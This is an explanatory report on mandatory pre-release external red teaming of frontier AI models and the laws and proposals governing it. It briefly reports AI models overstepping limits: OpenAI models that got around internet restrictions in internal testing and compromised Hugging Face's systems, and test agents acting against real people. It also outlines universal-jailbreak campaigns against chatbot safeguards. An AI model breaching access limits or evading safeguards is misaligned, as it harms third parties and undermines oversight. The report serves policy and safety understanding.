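# Mandatory external red teaming of frontier AI models before release: government testing or researcher API access

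## What is external red teaming, and what are the two ways to organise it?

Red teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its failures before others do. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large language model or a product built on one. Most of the work is writing inputs that draw out something the developer meant to prevent, such as instructions for a weapon or working code for breaking into a computer system. Red teaming is external when the people doing it do not work for the model's developer. Proposals to make it compulsory cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Laws identify these models by computing power, revenue or tested ability. The proposals call for testing before release, when the developer can still change a model or hold it back.

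There are two main ways to organise external red teaming. In government testing, one public body tests models under agreements or legal powers. In researcher API access, many outside researchers query a model through an interface the developer runs, without holding the model's files.

The term "red teaming" comes from American war games of the early 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet side. Computer security later adopted the practice, but *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. OpenAI was an early exception. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says the company has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In August of that year it began recruiting experts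 to attack GPT-4, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts their final number at more than 50. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Governments became involved that November, when the British prime minister Rishi Sunak announced a state testing institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), had begun testing models before their release by February 2024. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026). Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies.

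### How red teaming differs from benchmarks and audits

People use the term "red teaming" loosely. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry exercises and the research literature and found no settled view of what AI red teaming is or what role it can play in regulation. They thought it valuable as a broad idea, but warned that offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". The *GPT-4 Technical Report* uses a narrower definition from earlier work, "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often by dedicated teams that adopt an attacker's mindset and methods.

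A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a score. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute builds such sets. Domain experts write the marking rubrics, and a language model calibrated against human experts' scores grades the answers. This is quick and covers many areas, but the questions do not resemble real use, and AISI does not make strong claims from them alone. A red teamer can try a new line of questioning when one fails and follow up on anything revealing in the model's answers. This takes human time, so red teaming usually covers fewer areas, and AISI's testers usually run each scenario only once. The institute also runs human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

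Red teaming also differs from benchmarking in what it tests. Benchmarks mostly measure a model on its own, whereas Microsoft's red teamers imitate real attacks on the whole product, including the software around the model, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

An audit covers more than a benchmark or a red-team exercise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to establish that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Suppose a company states that its filter blocks questions about biological weapons. A benchmark would measure how many of a thousand stored questions the filter missed. A red team would try to get one question through by any means it could think of. An auditor would ask for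 records showing that the filter runs for every customer, and would ask who has the authority to switch it off. The auditor may well use the red team's report as evidence, which is one reason people confuse auditing with red teaming.

### One exercise, from threat to retest

An exercise that AISI ran with OpenAI between May and August 2025, which the company describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), shows the usual sequence.

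The threat was a person who wants a chatbot's help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI's safeguards included models that monitored conversations and a system that banned accounts. AISI's team, which combined people skilled at attacking AI systems with biosecurity experts, tried to find universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests.

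The testers made their attempts by hand and with automated tools. When an attempt succeeds, the tester has to record it in enough detail for the developer to reproduce the failure. In OpenAI's campaigns generally, according to Ahmad and colleagues, a record contains the prompt, the model's output, the type of harm, a severity rating and how the tester arrived at that rating. AISI's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes, to some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by further training its classifiers, the small models that sort text into permitted and forbidden. AISI then attacked the strengthened version and the cycle repeated, with meetings about once a week, through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

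By the end, AISI could still find universal attacks on the full system. But these took sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. AISI also had help that no criminal would have, including details of the safeguards' design and an exemption from account bans. The exercise showed that attacks had become harder and more conspicuous, but were still possible. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the institute's red team was still able to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, after about six hours.

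### What a tester can reach

An application programming interface (API) lets outside software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. A model consists of its weights, which are numbers set by training, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model without the developer. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a capable model from giving harmful answers. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, screening inputs and outputs with classifiers, and monitoring accounts. A helpful-only model is a version that the developer has trained or set not to refuse. Testers use it to measure what a model can do without safeguards, because when the ordinary version refuses, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard has hidden it.

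Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels:

- Black-box access lets a tester send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a view of some internals, for instance the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.
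- White-box access opens everything, including the ability to retrain the model.

The other terms don't determine the level of access. A tester who queries a helpful-only model still has only black-box access, because she sees only its outputs. A developer can also offer some of the deeper tools through an API while keeping the weights to itself, so API access is not always black-box. How much access testers need is a separate dispute from who the testers should be.

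### The stages of a model's life

A frontier model passes through roughly four stages, and a test can fall in any of them.

A developer can give outside testers a snapshot of the model during training. Testing it gives early warning of raw abilities, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that the findings may be obsolete once the developer improves the model or adds safeguards. GPT-4 finished its basic training in August 2022, and outside experts tested several versions over the following months while OpenAI added protections.

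The next stage is internal use, when the company's staff and automated agents work with the model but customers do not. Most pre-release testing happens at this stage, because the term means testing a finished or nearly finished model before customers or the public can use it. Models can cause harm at this stage too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI models, during internal testing, got around restrictions on internet access and compromised the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. A test timed to the release date would have come too late to prevent this.

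Some models then go to a limited group. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement. Limited release blurs the meaning of "before release" because selected partners already have the model. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, addresses this. It provides for government access for up to 30 days before a model reaches other trusted partners.

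After public release, testers can attack exactly what users have, with every safeguard running. This is the most realistic test of the product and the easiest to arrange, but users are already exposed to any flaws testers find. It also measures the underlying model poorly, because safeguards can hide what the model is able to do and usage limits restrict how many trials a tester can run. AISI recommends retesting a released model when the developer connects new tools to it or when outsiders discover better ways to draw out its abilities.

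Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can affect tests at any stage because it may change how the model behaves. AISI studies it as a separate research subject.

### Why outsiders, and which ones

Developers also run their own red teams, which suit some jobs better because they can start earlier and see trade secrets that a company would not show to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why these teams are not enough. First, a developer cannot foresee every risk its system poses to the outside world, especially when a close-knit team has come to share the same assumptions. Second, the company that judges whether a model is safe also profits from shipping it on time, so its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Sunak made the second point to the New York Times: "Companies can't be left to mark their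 own homework."

The record so far supports them. The large developers all have safety teams, yet AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. This shows that outside testers find problems the developer's own team missed or left unfixed. The gaps don't prove that internal testing is careless, since a developer has to close every opening to keep attackers out.

Testers from outside a company are not necessarily independent of it, however. OpenAI chose the GPT-4 testers itself, and acknowledged in its report that this choice favoured people with higher degrees or industry experience and with ties to English-speaking Western countries. It said the choice probably also favoured the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. Much of the debate over the two ways of organising red teaming is about who should choose the testers. The table compares how the two generally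 worked in late 2026.

| | Government testing | Researcher API access |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | One public body, such as AISI or CAISI | Many academics, non-profit groups and independent specialists |
| With what access | Often deep: helpful-only models, unfinished safeguards, internal documents | Mostly black-box queries, though a developer can offer more |
| When | Before release if the developer agrees, and again afterwards | Before release by invitation, otherwise on the public product |
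| Who sees the results | The developer and parts of government; the public sees some | The researchers and the developer; the public if the terms allow |
| Who can stop a release | The developer; AISI has no regulatory power, and the US framework is voluntary | The developer; researchers can only warn or publish |

The difference in access is partly a matter of trust. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the two government bodies versions of its models ranging from wholly unprotected to fully guarded, along with the design of its safeguards and the live scores of its classifiers. No developer would send all this to thousands of strangers. Having many testers is still useful, though. Anthropic also runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and says these bring in many varied reports from a wide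 pool of talent, while expert teams are better at complex and subtle attacks.

Neither arrangement guarantees that the public learns what testers found. AISI keeps much of its research private, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American centre had stopped publishing its research. Private researchers depend on their terms of access. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer who gives outsiders access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Researchers who test without an invitation risk losing their accounts or being sued, so many of them want a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith research from both.

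The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to whether testing is mandatory. The June 2026 order lets American developers offer their models for testing and expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. British access also depends on developers' consent. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test. A law could end that uncertainty by requiring developers to submit their models for testing, but that requirement alone would not let anyone block the release of a model that did badly. Supporters of mandatory testing do not always say whether they also want a power to block release, which would be a much larger step.

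A third option is to pay private organisations to do the work. Brundage and colleagues favour a market of for-profit and non-profit auditors, partly so that safety does not depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and staff. Under some proposals, the state would license or recognise these auditors as independent verification organisations. A company that pays its own examiner creates a conflict of interest, so Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund the auditors.

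## Where is outside testing required before release, and where is it voluntary?

As of early December 2026, no U.S. federal or state law required an AI company to let outsiders test a frontier model before release. The European Union requires developers to test their most powerful models, and its Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions. In China, a company must file with the regulator before opening a chatbot to the public, but the tests for that filing mostly concern the political and social content of the chatbot's answers. In Britain, outside testing depends on developers' consent.

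"Mandatory testing" can mean that the law requires a developer to test its own model, requires it to admit outside testers, or lets an official keep the model off the market. A government can have one of these powers without the others. In June 2026, for example, American officials withdrew a model from public use although no American law required outside testing of it.

### Executive Order 14409

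The main federal document is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a version in May but called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks telephoned him that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that a "voluntary" review could turn into a licensing requirement. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing of advanced models mandatory. The signed order kept review voluntary and cut the review window from the May draft's 90 days to 30.

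Much of the order deals with defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks. Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to carry it out.

Section 3(a) directs the agencies to build a classified benchmarking process that measures how good AI models are at hacking and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The order does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, so a developer can't tell from the published text whether its model is covered and has to ask. Because the threshold depends only on hacking ability, a model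 that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would presumably not be covered.

Section 3(b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners, with protections for confidentiality and trade secrets;
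- help the government choose which trusted partners get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer two days of access and still comply. The order also does not require developers to wait for the results or fix what the testers find. Agencies may share their assessments with researchers "as appropriate", but the order gives independent researchers no access to the models.

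Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The clause appears to have been in the May draft already, because Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted it from a leaked copy a week before Trump signed the June order. An article in Just Security therefore appears to be wrong that the White House added it between the draft and the order.

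The order neither requires developers to take part nor penalizes those that refuse. The Congressional Research Service said this could leave gaps in coverage if major developers declined. It said gaps could also arise if the agencies set the criteria for covered models too narrowly or if reviewers had too little time.

Two clauses near the end of the order limit how much section 3(c) protects a company. One preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and under the other, the order creates no right enforceable in court. Section 3(c) therefore stops officials from treating the order as a licensing law, but they can still restrict a model if another statute gives them the power. Another commentary in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an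 attempt. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one such existing power, export control.

### The August framework and the September accord

The agencies met their deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had completed the framework and that officials were discussing next steps. The tests assess offensive cyber ability, and the government invites companies to take part but does not require it.

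The administration did not publish the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters a great deal to AISI, whose access to new American models was already in doubt.

CAISI had agreements with developers before the order. Under early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the government received major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

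On 29 September six companies signed a separate accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It contained four commitments but no deadlines, which followed in early December when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

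The deadline for hiring auditors is the closest thing to a federal requirement for outside scrutiny, but it is weak. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. A company could meet the deadline on 31 December and release a new model in January that its auditor had not examined.

### Does the voluntary review already work like an approval?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the main proposals in Congress on 4 December. It mentioned in passing that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It gave no examples, but two cases from June and July are relevant to the claim.

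Anthropic released its model Fable for general use on 9 June, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and the related model Mythos. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export licence for a particular item, after researchers discovered that people could get past the models' safeguards. Mills describes this as the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. Public access to Fable ended, but later Fable models reached the public, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored one, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

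In the other case, OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but that day it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out this sequence and argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional.

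GPT-5.6 is better evidence for Hashim and colleagues' claim than Fable. The finished model's public launch was delayed twelve days until officials agreed to it, although no law required their agreement. In Fable's case, the government acted after the model was public, which is closer to a product recall than to an approval. Fable does show what the government could do to a company that ignored a request.

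The Center for American Progress opposes this administration on many issues, and its article reads as one-sided criticism. Adam Conner wrote both that article and the October piece on the framework's open questions, so the two should not count as independent sources. But *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion on the day of the limited launch, calling the order a de facto involuntary regime of licensing and preapproval.

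Both cases happened before the agencies finished the framework in August, though, and they involve only two companies. They show that the government can delay or reverse a release when it is worried enough, but not that every developer has to wait for permission, as it would under a licensing law that made unapproved releases an offence. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether officials have since cleared each major model or only received notice of it.

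A company under a published licensing rule would know what it had to prove, how long officials could take and where it could appeal. OpenAI had no published rules to rely on in June. Because of the secrecy, the public also cannot tell what tests GPT-5.6 went through in those twelve days, or whether the delay made the model safer.

### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues identify three serious federal bills on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who would do the testing and whether a developer would need permission before every release.

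Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Beyer's press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including deployment to the company's own staff. Testing at that point could catch the kind of harm that OpenAI's models caused when they broke into another company's systems during internal testing. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

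The sponsors' summary in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could go further. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capability, and would make developers liable for some unintended actions their models take against other people.

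Hashim and colleagues rate the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but object to its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, routine testing would have begun around mid-2028.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It is a full licensing law, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the model, and the official deciding whether to approve it would rely on their report.

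The FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three, also relies on independent verification organisations, but it is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. They had taken it from a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* summarised the bill's main duties as independent audits and transparency reports for large frontier developers. Trahan has since revised the bill, and by December Obernolte was no longer formally attached to it, though the two were still talking.

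The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), illustrates the high threshold such bills set. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had noted that the parent draft lacked the single-incident condition, so smaller harms could apparently add up to the threshold. Under the July text, a model that helped a thousand fraudsters steal $2 million each would not meet the definition.

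Supporters of private verifiers argue that a government can't write technical rules fast enough. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, which campaigns for this approach. In the sponsors' announcement of the FRONTIER Act, published by Capitol Releases, he called for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Supporters of the SAFE AI Act want the government to do the testing, and Jacobs argued for it by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills give the work to appointed examiners. Their comparison doesn't mention a general right for researchers to query a model before release.

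In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described talks among senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, which Reuters had first reported. The senators were considering a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block certain models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September.

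Anthropic was meanwhile showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the leaked text. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine companies and their models, and would report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results.

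Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that this draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. His objection makes sense given the Fable case, in which the Commerce Department restricted a model in June without having to prove publicly that 50 deaths were imminent. The draft could limit a power that officials already use.

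All the bills will lapse if they have not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### California, New York and Illinois

State laws already bind frontier developers, mainly by requiring them to document and publish what they do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois around transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which explain how a company assesses and limits severe risks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish these frameworks.

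California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its heavier duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report on how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none would apparently comply by saying so. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives the attorney general no power to approve or refuse a release.

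*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains this light approach. Because the technology changes quickly, an early rule may lock in a bad practice, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. The report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. This gap is serious because a published framework shows what a company has promised, but not whether anyone outside the company has tested those promises.

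New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation. As in California, developers mainly have to publish and report, and they can release a model without letting an outside tester examine it first.

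Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes this as the first such state requirement. But the audits aren't tied to releases, so a company could release four models between one audit and the next. The state could still learn from the audit whether the company followed its own testing procedures for those models.

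California may also come to require outside checks. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that aims to place independent verifiers inside frontier companies and to develop a "kill switch" for rogue models, according to Newsroom America, and in September he named four experts to advise on it. The state's recommendations followed on 18 November and call for baseline standards set by the state. They were still proposals when Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reviewed them five days later. On 7 December, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on the Assure Act, a bill that would put private auditors inside large developers and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models as well as their release.

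The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists policymakers, industry leaders and advocacy groups among those now calling for independent assessment. They agree much less on what the assessor would examine. Third-party assessment can mean auditing whether a company keeps its promises or red teaming its newest model, and a law can require the audit without requiring red teaming.

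### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes testing mandatory for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming. According to the Act's introductory text, providers should do this particularly before a model first goes on the market. The text also allows either internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", so a developer could satisfy the article using only its own staff.

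The pressure to use outside testers comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and the rest must show it some other way. Most large Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

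That chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests, with two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process, so minor updates don't need a full examination. It can also skip them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

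The exception for a failed search could leave much of the rule without effect. Qualified testers are scarce, and the developer is the first to judge who is qualified. A developer that set demanding security conditions and a tight schedule might find no tester willing to accept them, and then release the model without outside testing. The Commission could challenge the developer's account of its search, but probably only after the model was on sale.

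The Code also provides for wider access once a model is on the market. Signatories commit to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released versions and to versions with the fewest safeguards, such as helpful-only models. They can provide this access through an API. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, which amounts to a safe harbour. Of the rules now in effect in the places compared here, the Code comes closest to making researcher API access an expectation, though this access is for selected evaluators and comes after release.

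The EU AI Act's duties on providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or by examining source code. It can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider does not need the Commission's approval before launching a model.

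### China and the United Kingdom

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and, before launch, file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Authorities can order a provider that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

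A technical document from February 2024 specifies the tests. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from material that offends "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Human checkers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The provider can run this assessment itself or hire an outside body. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials also question models directly.

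Unlike American proposals for mandatory testing, the Chinese system is already in force and can block a model's public release. But its fixed bank of questions with a pass mark is more like a benchmark than a red-team exercise, and the questions were not designed to measure how much a model could help someone attack a power grid. The Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so the filing would not cover dangerous behaviour during internal use.

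Britain has the most experienced government testers, but testing there is voluntary. The Labour government announced in July 2024 that it intended to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, AISI still could not demand access to a model, and a developer that refused faced no legal penalty. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a private member's bill in March 2025 that would create an AI authority and require businesses to admit auditors the authority has accredited. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support.

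### Duties to test, duties to admit outsiders, and powers to block

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The three federal bills appear as their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Must the developer test? | Must it admit outsiders? | Can officials block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 and framework | In effect, voluntary | No | No; it may offer up to 30 days' access | Not under the order, but Commerce used export controls in June 2026 |
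| US accord of September 2026 | Voluntary pledge by six companies | No fixed test | Each company pledged to hire an auditor by 31 December | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | It must publish and follow a risk framework | No; it must disclose outsiders' role | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | It must publish a safety framework | No | No approval stage |
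| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in 2027, audits from 2028 | It must publish a safety framework | Yes, for a yearly audit | No approval stage |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act enforceable from August 2026; Code voluntary | Yes, including adversarial testing | Under the Code, with two exceptions | Not in advance; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Chinese Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Yes, for many public services | Officials review the filing and can question the model | Yes |
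| United Kingdom | No statute on frontier testing | No | No | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Models must meet government standards | Yes, government evaluators | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December 2026 | Yes, to obtain approval | Yes, independent verification organisations | Yes; every covered release needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes, independent verification organisations | Yes, for dangerous models |

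## How does a government body test a model before release?

Testing is voluntary in Britain and the United States, so a government test starts with an agreement and ends with the developer deciding whether to release the model. In 2025, AISI and CAISI went through most of the steps in between when they tested the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic later described the work in some detail.

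### The agreement

CAISI's access to Anthropic's models dates from August 2024, when the centre, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda also provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce the models' risks. The centre also planned to work with its British counterpart, AISI, to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long since superseded.

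On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its existing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memoranda, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That count appears to include tests done after release. NIST gave no list or breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many models CAISI examined early enough to affect a launch.

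AISI expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

### Delivering the model

For the Opus tests, Anthropic gave the two institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. It also supplied the models at different levels of protection, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Testers used the helpful-only version to judge how much harmful content an attack on the guarded version had actually extracted.

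Anthropic also gave the institutes its internal reports on its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and its detailed content policy, including specific requests the model should refuse. Without such documents, testers can spend days rediscovering old flaws. Anthropic found that the documents helped the government teams focus on the areas most worth testing.

OpenAI made similar arrangements when AISI tested its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI let the testers read the written reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and it switched off individual protections so the testers could test others separately. As results came in, its engineers built custom set-ups for the next round. Such testing requires work from the developer, which is one reason a law that merely required companies to "provide access" might achieve little.

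NIST reported that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI also tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* described these conditions after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations in July 2026.

### Choosing the dangers and measuring them

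AISI concentrates on risks to national security and public safety. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers four areas that matter most for a release decision:

- cyber attack, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software;
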